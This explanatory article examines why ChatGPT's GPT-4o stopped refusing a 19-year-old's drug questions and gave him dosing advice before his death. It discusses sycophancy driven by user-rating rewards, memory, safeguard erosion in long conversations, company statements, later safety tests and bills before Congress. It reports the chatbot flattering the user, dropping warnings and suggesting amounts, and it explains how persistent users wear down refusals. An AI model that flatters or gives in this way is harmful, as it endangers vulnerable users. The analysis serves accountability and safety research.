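The Model Spec's written rules mostly reach the model through examples and scores, so it learns an approximation of them, which is most reliable on questions like those in its training. Ordinary software, by contrast, can be written to block every message containing a certain word. PPC Land is therefore probably wrong to link the April 2024 refusal to "hard-coded content policies". The family is asking the court to order hard-coded refusals for questions about illicit drugs, which would need something more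 rigid than this training.

Filters provide a second layer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers, separate programs that estimate whether a reply breaks the rules, and says that ChatGPT automatically blocks the replies they flag. A stricter threshold stops more dangerous replies but also blocks more harmless conversations. OpenAI admitted that some content had got past the classifiers, usually because they underestimated its severity. The post is mainly about self-harm, and it is unclear whether any classifier checked Nelson's chats for drug advice.

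Developers can't simply inspect a model to find out why a refusal failed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told SFGATE that building a model is "much more like growing a biological entity" than coding an app.

### How do small failure rates add up?

Suppose a safeguard has a small chance *p* of failing on each reply to a dangerous question, and the replies are independent of one another. The chance that it holds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

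| Dangerous questions asked | Chance of at least one failure if *p* is 0.1% | If *p* is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

These values of *p* are invented, and nobody has published a count of Nelson's questions about drugs. But he was sending about 1,400 messages a month towards the end, so even a safeguard that failed very rarely could have failed at least once.

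The formula explains an occasional bad answer better than it explains what happened to Nelson. At a failure rate of 1%, ChatGPT would have refused him 99 times for every time it helped. But the published chats from May 2025 show it helping repeatedly, sometimes for hours, which suggests that the failure rate had risen.

Real replies aren't independent either. The model reads the conversation so far before writing each reply, so one answer can make another more likely. Users may also ask again after a refusal or ask for more detail after an answer. A new version of the model can change the odds of a refusal for every question at once.

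Failures therefore tend to cluster. Suppose 100 people each ask 100 dangerous questions, and the chatbot gives bad answers to 1% of them. If the failures are independent, about 63 people get at least one bad answer. If the failures all fall on one person, that person gets 100 bad answers and the other 99 people get none. A company that looked only at the average failure rate could not tell these situations apart.

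### Did the new model have different rules?

OpenAI can change how readily a model refuses by retraining it or by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. It did both with GPT-4o. OpenAI says it had released five major updates focused on the model's personality and helpfulness by 2 May 2025. Nelson may therefore have used several versions under the same name, and any update could have made the model less likely to refuse.

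The family's lawyers point to the Model Spec. According to PPC Land's report on the complaint, the version for GPT-4o instructed the model to "inform, not influence" on topics including drug use, and not to sound "judgmental" or "preachy". It also included the caveat that information alone may influence people.

A rule against preaching could have weakened ChatGPT's refusals indirectly, even though it didn't permit the model to recommend doses and OpenAI's policy still ruled out detailed guidance on illicit drug use. A chatbot can decline politely, but ChatGPT's early refusals to Nelson came with warnings about his health. A scoring system that marked down preachy replies could easily have marked down many refusals too. The model would then have learned to refuse less often without anyone deciding that it should recommend doses.

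The dates are consistent with this explanation, but the new model did not answer everything. In the chat of 3 February 2025 about Xanax and cannabis, it first gave a warning and then gave advice. The model had not obviously changed between those messages, so either something in the conversation made the difference or the model was inconsistent enough to give either reply.

### Could sycophancy explain it?

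The training that produces refusals can also produce sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who rate its replies, making the replies look better without improving them. People often prefer agreement, so a model trained partly on their preferences learns to agree.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It reported that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

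In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account in May, it added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a refusal scores 1.0 for safety and 0.2 for how much users like it, while a risky but friendly answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If safety counts for 70% of the total and users' liking for 30%, the refusal scores higher, 0.76 to 0.55. If safety counts for 40% and liking for 60%, the risky answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.52, so training favours it even though safety still counts towards the total.

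Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The withdrawn update almost certainly did not produce the worst advice to Nelson. It was in general use for only a few days, and none of his published chats comes from that period. All the dated exchanges from May 2025 came after OpenAI restored the earlier version. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but the company was describing the update it had just withdrawn.

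That doesn't rule out a problem with the earlier version. OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and some of Nelson's chats are consistent with sycophancy. On 17 May, ChatGPT went along with his request not to hear about medical dangers, and on 26 May it praised his plan to take more cough syrup. According to the complaint, it also quickly reversed its position when he expressed even mild displeasure.

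Sycophancy explains the last conversation less well, because in the published excerpts Nelson doesn't argue with the warning or press for a dose before ChatGPT suggests one.

### What difference did memory make?

When ChatGPT's memory is on, the model can receive stored notes about a user along with a new message, even in a new chat. These notes can make the reply safer by helping the model detect a danger, or more accommodating by leading it to follow the user's preferences.

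*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility with 38 students at US colleges. The students sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without information from these conversations. Another model judged whether the replies were too agreeable, for example by failing to point out that the user had done something wrong.

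Adding a memory profile, a short summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user, increased agreeable replies by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Meta's Llama 4 Scout, but adding the full conversations increased that model's agreeable replies by 25%. Neither made a significant difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Jain and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and their results show that memory doesn't make every model sycophantic.

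*Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a similar result from tests of three memory systems and five models. Models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chats directly, and extracting notes from those chats accounted for much of the increase. One plausible reason is that a short note keeps the user's interests but leaves out the discussion around them. A note that Nelson was interested in drugs could carry over into a new chat without ChatGPT's earlier warnings about them.

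OpenAI was more cautious in May 2025, saying it had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

ChatGPT's personalised advice is good evidence that memory affected Nelson's chats, but it is much less clear that memory weakened the refusals. Because Nelson's ChatGPT memory was full, SFGATE infers that his past chats "heavily informed" the replies. But the amount ChatGPT had stored doesn't show how much any one note affected an answer.

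ChatGPT's notes about his drug problem should also have made it more cautious. A pharmacist who knew that a customer misused several drugs would be more careful about recommending another. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT used this information to personalise its advice instead of referring him to professionals, and most of the published replies from May 2025 fit that description.

### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

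OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured this effect in three models that anyone can download, using one request for specialised medical advice and another for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A separate classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

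These were the shares of safe replies to the medical request:

| Model | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | 85% | 38% | 15% |

On the weapons request, all three models started at 100% and fell to between 36% and 44% by the 51st reply. For the sixth-reply figures, the researchers used every branch of conversation trees with 2,048 paths each and repeated the process ten times. For the longer conversations, they sampled 2,500 per model and request.

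The results also show that the independence assumption can fail badly. OpenAI's model gave an unsafe first reply to the medical request 10% of the time. If that rate had stayed constant and each reply had been independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in six would have been 47%. In the experiment, the sixth reply alone was unsafe 54% of the time.

The simulated user's messages generally became milder while the replies kept getting worse, so steadily rising aggression does not explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions, which stay in the conversation, make further concessions more likely. They add that a mild-looking message may still serve a harmful aim.

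The researchers did not test GPT-4o, and they relied on a single classifier without human checks. Their simulated user was also designed to be persistent, whereas Nelson sometimes pressed for an answer and in other chats just kept talking. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) proposes testing these two situations separately in mental health conversations, including some about substance use, because a model's limits may weaken gradually or fail when a user deliberately probes them.

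Two of Nelson's chats fit the idea of gradual erosion. In one, on 17 May 2025, the chatbot's replies softened over ten hours. In the other, it praised his cough syrup plan more than nine hours into the chat. But the change on 3 February took only a short exchange, and on his last night the warning and the suggested amount came in one message, so the length of the chat can't be the main explanation in either case.

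The complaint explains the long chats differently. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The family alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a compressed window, so that early warnings dropped out of it. Salmani and Lewis's explanation depends on early messages staying in the window. Both effects are possible in a very long chat, where the first warning may have dropped out while more recent concessions remain. The full logs would show how much text came between the warnings and the later advice.

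### Did the safety questions get past the refusals?

A worried parent, a nurse and someone about to take a drug might all ask whether a drug combination is safe, and an answer that helps one of them can endanger another. Refusing all of them would withhold warnings from people who intend to take the drug anyway, which is the usual argument for harm reduction.

OpenAI's tests were not well suited to a user like Nelson. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the safety tests that could stop a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", though it also tested answers about health and suicide. Nelson was not malicious, and he presented many of his questions as attempts to avoid harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something different alongside earlier signs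 of distress.

Tests suggest that the models' health advice often missed important points. SFGATE reported that, on OpenAI's measures, the version Nelson used scored 32% on "realistic" health conversations and 0% on "hard" ones. The scores combine various criteria, so 32% doesn't mean that the other 68% of replies in realistic conversations were dangerous. The complaint also cites a test with 60 cases written by clinicians and 960 replies, in which OpenAI's system missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. According to PPC Land, some of the missed cases involved respiratory failure.

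However, wording alone can't explain the change in Nelson's case, because ChatGPT had refused his questions about safety in 2023 and early 2024. If it later answered similar questions, a change in how the model responded was probably more important than his wording.

### Did OpenAI loosen the safeguards to keep users engaged?

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT refused a question and later answered it. The family says OpenAI removed protections and designed GPT-4o to prolong conversations because it wanted people to use ChatGPT more. Meetali Jain, one of the family's lawyers, calls it "deliberately designed to maximize engagement with users, whatever the cost" in the Tech Justice Law press release.

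Some evidence makes this plausible. OpenAI looked at usage patterns as well as users' ratings when it tested updates. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. In the study of ChatGPT's advice to teenagers that PBS covered, the chatbot volunteered follow-up information nearly half the time, including music playlists for a drug-fuelled party, and it did much the same for Nelson.

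But a commercial interest in engagement doesn't show that OpenAI weakened refusals to increase it. The company may have wanted fewer refusals because ChatGPT was rejecting reasonable health questions. Follow-up offers can also result from training a model to be helpful. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days even though the users who tested it had seemed to like it, which is some evidence against the claim that it put engagement above everything else. In August 2025 the company wrote that "our goal isn't to hold people's attention", but a company facing criticism over deaths would probably say so whether or not it was true.

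OpenAI's internal records could settle much of this. The family's explanation would be far stronger if the records showed that staff had measured how refusals affected usage, knew that fewer refusals meant more dangerous drug advice, and released the model anyway to increase use. Evidence that the model was rewarded for longer conversations would also support it. The explanation would be much weaker if the records showed that OpenAI had relaxed refusals to improve health information and had tested the effect on drug questions, or that GPT-4o refused those questions as often as the previous model.

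An experiment could show why the chatbot stopped refusing, though not why OpenAI made its choices. If OpenAI has kept the old models, researchers could put Nelson's questions to GPT-4o and its predecessor, with and without his stored memory, both in new chats and at the points in the original chats where he asked them. They would need to test each of the eight combinations many times because the replies vary. If GPT-4o gave doses even in a new chat without memory, the model itself would be the main cause. If it did so only with the stored memory or the long conversation, the family would have a weaker case that the launch of GPT-4o alone ended the refusals, but a stronger one about memory or the handling of long chats.

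## Does it settle the matter that the model was discontinued?

Discontinuing the model doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than eight months after Nelson died, so nobody can now get the same advice from that model in ChatGPT. But the withdrawal doesn't show who was responsible for the advice, or whether newer models would answer the same questions better. OpenAI has published evidence that its later models do better in mental health conversations. There is less independent evidence on drug questions, and it is less favourable. No published test is known to cover the models that ChatGPT runs in December 2026.

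### What has OpenAI said about the case?

OpenAI first commented in January 2026, when SFGATE published its investigation. Kayla Wood, a spokesperson, called the death "a heartbreaking situation". She wrote that OpenAI designs its models to answer sensitive questions with factual information, to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, and to encourage people to seek real-world support. She didn't explain why ChatGPT had given Nelson dosing information.

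In May, after the family sued, Drew Pusateri added that the version Nelson had used was no longer available. He also told Gizmodo that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care" and that OpenAI had kept improving its responses with advice from mental health experts. He said today's safeguards are meant to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide users to real-world help. CBS News received much the same statement, which also repeated January's expression of sympathy.

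OpenAI is not known to have made a new statement after Turner-Scott testified in September. CINA Radio's summary of her testimony includes no reply from the company, so the May statement remains its public answer to her.

OpenAI has expressed sympathy, but it has not said that the advice was wrong or that it withdrew the model because of advice like it. Nor has it publicly blamed Nelson, although SFGATE notes that in an earlier case OpenAI defended itself by saying that a user who killed himself had broken its terms of use. OpenAI also says that the old version is gone and that the safeguards are better, and outsiders can check both claims at least in part.

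### When did GPT-4o leave ChatGPT?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice. It first did so on 7 August 2025, about ten weeks after Nelson's death, when it launched GPT-5 as the standard model for everyone. Many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and university customers could keep using it until 3 April inside custom chatbots they had built. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that most had moved to GPT-5.2. The company has since released newer models.

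When Wood made the first statement in January, subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, the model that the family blames. OpenAI could not yet say that the model had been discontinued, as it could by May.

OpenAI gave low use, not safety, as its reason for retiring GPT-4o. That makes the retirement less significant in this dispute than a safety recall, which would at least have acknowledged a defect.

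Software developers also kept access to the model for longer through OpenAI's API, a paid connection that lets other companies build its models into their own products. OpenAI said in January that the retirement from ChatGPT did not change the API. In mid-February it removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o but left older, dated versions in place. CBS News paraphrased the May statement as meaning that the version was "no longer available to the public", which is right about ChatGPT but probably too broad about GPT-4o in general. It is unclear whether developers can still use any version of GPT-4o in December 2026.

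The withdrawal creates a problem for the family because outside researchers can no longer put Nelson's questions to the version of ChatGPT he used. The dated API versions may differ from it. Only OpenAI could now repeat his conversations properly, if it has kept the old model.

### How strong is OpenAI's case?

OpenAI can argue that any fault lay in GPT-4o, which it has replaced, and that it trained the replacements differently with help from clinicians. On this view, it would be unfair to judge current products by GPT-4o's mistakes, and restricting those products could keep useful health information from people who have no doctor to ask.

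OpenAI's own figures support part of this. When it launched GPT-5, it reported that sycophantic replies in its targeted tests had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6%. That drop is relevant to the softened warnings and the praise in Nelson's chats.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported on an updated GPT-5, for which more than 170 mental health clinicians had helped to write ideal replies and grade the model's answers. In difficult test conversations, the clinicians found fewer undesirable replies than with GPT-4o:

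| Subject of the conversation | Replies graded | Fall in undesirable replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

OpenAI also said the updated model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations, where the company had earlier admitted its safeguards could weaken.

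These are real improvements if the figures are right, but they are relative. A 52% fall means the newer model still gave 48 undesirable replies for every 100 from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose hard cases, so either model would go wrong much less often in ordinary conversations. OpenAI also set the standard that the clinicians graded against.

The bigger weakness is that none of the three categories is drug advice, and Nelson's last question was about nausea. Pusateri's statement mentions mental health experts and clinicians in general, but not toxicologists or addiction specialists, who would know most about the mixture that killed him.

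GPT-4o scored 32% on realistic conversations in OpenAI's health testing. SFGATE reported that a more advanced model scored much higher in August 2025, but still below 70%. The scores cover more than safety, so the rise doesn't measure how much less often the newer model gave dangerous advice.

### What replaced the plain refusal?

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle risky questions differently from its earlier models. It had mostly taught those models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer in full or refuse. That works badly for questions that are harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

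OpenAI calls its newer method "safe completion". The model may answer fully, give only the safe part of an answer, or refuse and suggest an alternative. Reinforcement learning scores each reply for safety and helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. A refusal that gives a reason and points to a better source of help can receive some credit for helpfulness.

Invented scores for a question about mixing two sedating drugs show why multiplication matters, and where the method could go wrong:

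| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives an amount with no warning | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Refuses and adds nothing | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Explains the danger and when to call for help, gives no amount | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Warns, then gives an amount; the scorer spots the danger | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Warns, then gives an amount; the scorer misses the danger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

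An answer that scores zero for safety gets no reward, however much the user wanted it. The third reply gets the highest reward as long as the scorer detects what is wrong with the fourth. If the scorer treats the warning as proof of safety, training favours the kind of reply Nelson got on his last night.

OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, particularly on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. GPT-5's failures were also less severe. But the comparison didn't include GPT-4o, the model Nelson used, so it doesn't measure the improvement over that model.

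Safe completion is a sensible way to avoid the problem with curt refusals. A reply that explained the danger of mixing depressants, without giving an amount, might have helped Nelson more than the early refusals did. The fixed refusals his family wants would be easier to check but would bring that problem back. Which approach is safer depends on how often the newer models misclassify dangerous answers as safe, and OpenAI has published no figure for this on recreational drugs.

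OpenAI has added safeguards outside the model as well. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has been able to pass a sensitive conversation to a slower model that reasons before replying. The company also introduced parental controls and age estimation, which are meant for users younger than Nelson was.

### What does the family say to this?

Turner-Scott's complaint is about what OpenAI did while GPT-4o was in use. She told CBS News that the chatbot could stop a conversation when its makers programmed it to, and that "they took away the programming that did that". Replacing the model later doesn't address that complaint. A carmaker that ends production of a car may still be held responsible for earlier crashes. The early refusals and the later improvements suggest that safer replies were technically possible, though they don't prove that OpenAI knew how to produce them reliably in 2024.

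The family also disputes that the danger has passed. In the statement her lawyers released in May, Turner-Scott said a court should force OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until the company has shown it is safe through "rigorous scientific testing and independent oversight". Other families have raised similar concerns about medication. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, died after ChatGPT helped her reduce her medicine, and that her parents have sued OpenAI over her death.

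There is some tension between OpenAI's statements and its marketing. Pusateri said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. But in December 2025, according to SFGATE, Altman told the television host Jimmy Fallon that many people had contacted the company to say ChatGPT had suggested the right test for their condition and they were now cured. OpenAI could reply that it wants people to take such suggestions to a doctor, as the patients in Altman's story did. But a 19-year-old who has just read a confident answer about his symptoms may not realize that he should still see a doctor. Angus Scott, Nelson's stepfather, told CBS News that without proper safety protocols ChatGPT can dispense medical knowledge "in a way that is very dangerous to people".

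### How does ChatGPT Health work?

ChatGPT Health is a separate area within ChatGPT for questions about health and wellness. OpenAI began a limited release in January 2026. Users can connect medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health, then ask the chatbot for help with tasks such as understanding a blood test or preparing for an appointment.

Health stores its chats, files and memory separately from a person's ordinary chats. It can use some context from those chats, but OpenAI says that health information is not carried back into them and that the company does not train its main models on Health conversations. Pusateri told Gizmodo that more than 250 practising doctors in dozens of countries provide "continuous feedback" on the feature.

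OpenAI says Health is not for diagnosis or treatment and should support a doctor's care, not replace it. At launch, Health was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and only users in the United States could connect medical records. The limit on diagnosis is much harder to enforce than the limits on data and location, because it depends on how the model responds when someone describes symptoms and asks what to do.

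Medical records could make the advice safer. With access to them, a chatbot could warn someone who takes a benzodiazepine about other sedatives, even if they don't mention taking it. But ChatGPT's notes on Nelson's drug problem did not stop it from giving him dosing advice, and personal details may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Pausing ChatGPT Health would leave ordinary ChatGPT, where Nelson asked his questions, running. Bloomberg Law describes the family's request more broadly, as an order to pause healthcare-related products. Even that would probably not stop people from asking ordinary ChatGPT about drugs, unless the court also ordered the fixed refusals the family wants.

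### Have independent tests found the newer models safer?

The best-known test of ChatGPT's drug advice was published just before GPT-5's release, so it can't show whether OpenAI's later changes worked. In August 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT about subjects including drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. *Suicide Notes, Extreme Diet Plans* (Adarsh, 2025) reports that they classed more than half of its 1,200 replies as dangerous.

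In October 2025, the same group published a comparison of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, using 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. Researchers judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, against 43% of GPT-4o's. An invitation to continue appeared in 99% of GPT-5's replies, compared with 9% of GPT-4o's.

The gap of ten percentage points amounts to about a dozen replies, so chance could account for much of it. The group used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections. OpenAI responded that the test did not reflect improvements it had made to ChatGPT since early October. A campaign group may also count as harmful a partial answer that OpenAI would call a safe completion. Imran Ahmed, who runs the group, is hardly neutral, having told SFGATE that in a just world OpenAI would be bankrupt. Still, if the new training had made a large difference to such questions,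 GPT-5 should have done clearly better than GPT-4o, and it did not.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published the most rigorous test of ChatGPT Health in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The family's complaint cites this test, which used 60 cases. Doctors agreed on how urgently each patient needed care, and the researchers presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a relative played down the symptoms.

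ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it underestimated the urgency in 52% of the emergency cases, and told some patients to see a doctor within a day or two when their breathing was about to fail. In borderline cases, the odds that its advice would change were almost 12 times as high when friends or family made light of the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care.

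Nelson died because his breathing stopped, and ChatGPT had earlier gone along with his request not to hear about the dangers. The Mount Sinai result therefore suggests that two of the weaknesses in his chats may have outlasted GPT-4o. The study's cases described patients with medical conditions, not people choosing what to take, so it is not direct evidence about drug advice. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people normally use Health, where they can answer follow-up questions, and said it keeps updating the model.

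That objection is reasonable, but chatbots can also be less useful in real conversations than on written cases. In a University of Oxford trial with 1,298 people in the UK, also published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, chatbots on their own identified a relevant condition in about 95% of test cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, partly because they left out important details and partly because they missed good suggestions among poor ones. The trial used GPT-4o and two other older models, so it doesn't show how current models compare. But it shows why a model that scores well on written cases might not have saved someone who never mentioned that he had been drinking.

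In October 2026, the group Common Sense Media rated OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). This overall rating of a service for teenagers doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails on drug questions, least of all those from adults. But it is evidence against the idea that retiring GPT-4o solved ChatGPT's safety problems.

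No independent researchers are known to have tested the models ChatGPT uses in December 2026 with questions like Nelson's. Those models may be much safer than the ones the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Mount Sinai tested, since OpenAI has updated them several times, but so far the public has only OpenAI's own claims that they are.

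## What legislation did she urge, and would it have covered her son?

Turner-Scott urged Congress to pass AI safety legislation, but no published account of her testimony names a bill she supported. The GUARD Act, a chatbot bill that a Senate committee approved unanimously, mostly protects people under 18, but Nelson was an adult when he received all the publicly known drug advice that has a date. Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people of any age sue over defective AI systems, so it fits his case much better. Neither bill is known to have become law by December 2026.

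### What did she ask Congress to do?

Turner-Scott's most specific reported request was for Congress to say who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice, according to CINA Radio. Congress could answer most directly with a liability law, which would decide who must pay for harm. Mathrubhumi also covered her testimony but listed no demands. Her full statement may have contained more detail, possibly including the name of a bill.

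She has been more specific in her lawsuit than with Congress. In the suit, she seeks a pause on ChatGPT Health pending safety testing, and fixed refusals to questions about illicit drugs. Imposing these requirements on every company would take laws on testing and refusals as well as on liability. She may have wanted such laws from Congress too, but nobody has reported that she asked for them.

She had many bills to choose from. Four days before the first accounts of her testimony, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before, but warned that they might take a while to do it.

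### Which bills were before Congress?

Five bills come closest to what she has asked for in Congress or in court. The table describes them mainly as introduced, and committees may have changed some details since.

| Bill and main sponsors | Whom it protects | What it would do | Enforcement | Latest known step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GUARD Act:** Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Mostly under-18s | Require age checks, ban AI companions for minors, and make chatbots disclose that they are not human | US and state attorneys general; fines of up to $100,000 | Senate committee approval, 22–0, in 2026 |
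| **AI LEAD Act:** Dick Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Users of any age | Treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for unsafe designs and poor warnings | Lawsuits by injured people and by attorneys general | Introduction, September 2025 |
| **Kids Online Safety Act:** Marsha Blackburn (R), Blumenthal (D) | Under-17s | Make online platforms take reasonable care to prevent listed harms, including drug use | Mainly the Federal Trade Commission | Senate introduction, May 2025 |
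| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act:** Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | The public | Require federal testing of the most powerful models before release | Department of Energy; fines of at least $1 million a day | Introduction, September 2025 |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act:** Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | The public | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal testing and oversight exist | A new federal AI agency | Introduction, September 2026 |

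None of the five is known to have become law. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress convenes, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The AI LEAD Act will also need a new lead Democrat, because Durbin is retiring.

The GUARD Act had the most visible momentum. Hawley told Fox News that the committee had approved it despite a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". He demanded an immediate vote by the full Senate and threatened to force it if the Republican leader, John Thune, did not schedule one. There is no sign that the vote took place.

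In July 2024 the Senate approved an earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. Members of Congress introduced another batch of AI bills around 4 July 2026, including one to require chatbot safeguards for minors. Constantin (2026), in *Congress's AI bill pile-up*, judged that almost none of these bills were likely to pass.

### Would rules for minors have covered him?

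Rules for minors would have covered Nelson when he started using ChatGPT, but not when it advised him on drugs. He was 19 when he died on 31 May 2025, so he was born between 1 June 2005 and 31 May 2006. He was therefore 16 or 17 when he began using the chatbot in spring 2023, and 17 or 18 when he first asked about kratom that November. He had turned 18 by 31 May 2024, six months before the chatbot's first published answer about taking drugs.

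If the GUARD Act had been in force in spring 2023, OpenAI would have had to check Nelson's age, but ChatGPT might not have been off limits to him. The bill bans AI companions for minors, and its original text defined a companion as a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. A program that helped with homework and computer problems fit that definition poorly. By September 2024, when ChatGPT was telling him that he was never alone, it looked much more like a companion, but he was too old for the ban to apply.

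The ban might have helped him indirectly if it had kept him away from ChatGPT until he was 18. He might then never have come to rely on it, or he might have started a few months later.

The Kids Online Safety Act does mention drug use, but it would have stopped covering Nelson even sooner. It protects people under 17, and he turned 17 by the end of May 2023, months before his first known question about drugs. The bill was also written for social media, so it is doubtful that it covers chatbots. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's summary of events in Congress, records that Blumenthal suggested adding chatbot protections to the bill or passing them separately.

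Many members of Congress talk about chatbot safety as a children's issue. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Schakowsky (2026) acknowledged bereaved parents in the room as a House committee considered nine bills on 5 March 2026, and said Congress was failing in its duty "to protect kids online". Protecting children attracts support from both parties, and courts usually give lawmakers more room to do that than to restrict what adults can read.

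But adults can come to depend on chatbots just as heavily, and a law for minors would not protect them. Bowen Wan, the Seattle woman with epilepsy whose parents have also sued OpenAI, averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, The Straits Times reported. That is over four times Nelson's rate near the end of his life. She was lonely and had lost her job, and she used ChatGPT for decisions about her life as well as her medicine.

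#### Are age checks worth the loss of privacy?

A company can't identify minors without checking adults too. The GUARD Act as introduced would not let users simply state their age, so many would probably have to show an identity document or let software estimate their age from their face. Such records attract thieves, and in October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from one of its contractors.

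The bill's sponsors tried to limit this risk by restricting what companies may collect and share. A company could also estimate ages from the way people write, as OpenAI does. This requires no documents but is sometimes wrong. An 18-year-old like Nelson would have given up some privacy only to prove that the main protections didn't apply to him.

Age limits also raise a free speech problem. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in June 2025 that requires age checks on pornography sites, but in 2011 it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Chatbot conversations fall somewhere between the two. Congress could defend a ban on sexual chats with children fairly easily, but courts would be much more likely to strike down a ban on friendly conversation.

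### Would more warnings have helped?

Some of the GUARD Act's requirements would have applied to Nelson even though he was an adult. The original text requires every chatbot to disclose at the start of each conversation, and every 30 minutes afterward, that it is not human. Chatbots must also regularly tell users that they don't provide medical services and that users should consult a licensed professional.

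Nelson's cough syrup chat lasted more than nine hours, so he would have seen about 18 of these reminders that he was talking to a machine. He presumably knew that already. His mistake was to trust the machine's answers too much, and the reminders would not have corrected that.

The medical notice is more relevant, but it probably wouldn't have been enough. On his last night, ChatGPT gave him a much more specific warning, that the combination was dangerous, and then suggested an amount anyway. People also learn to ignore repeated notices. A requirement to describe the signs of an overdose and tell the user when to call for help might have done more, because he was already feeling sick when he asked.

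### Could mandatory testing have caught the problem?

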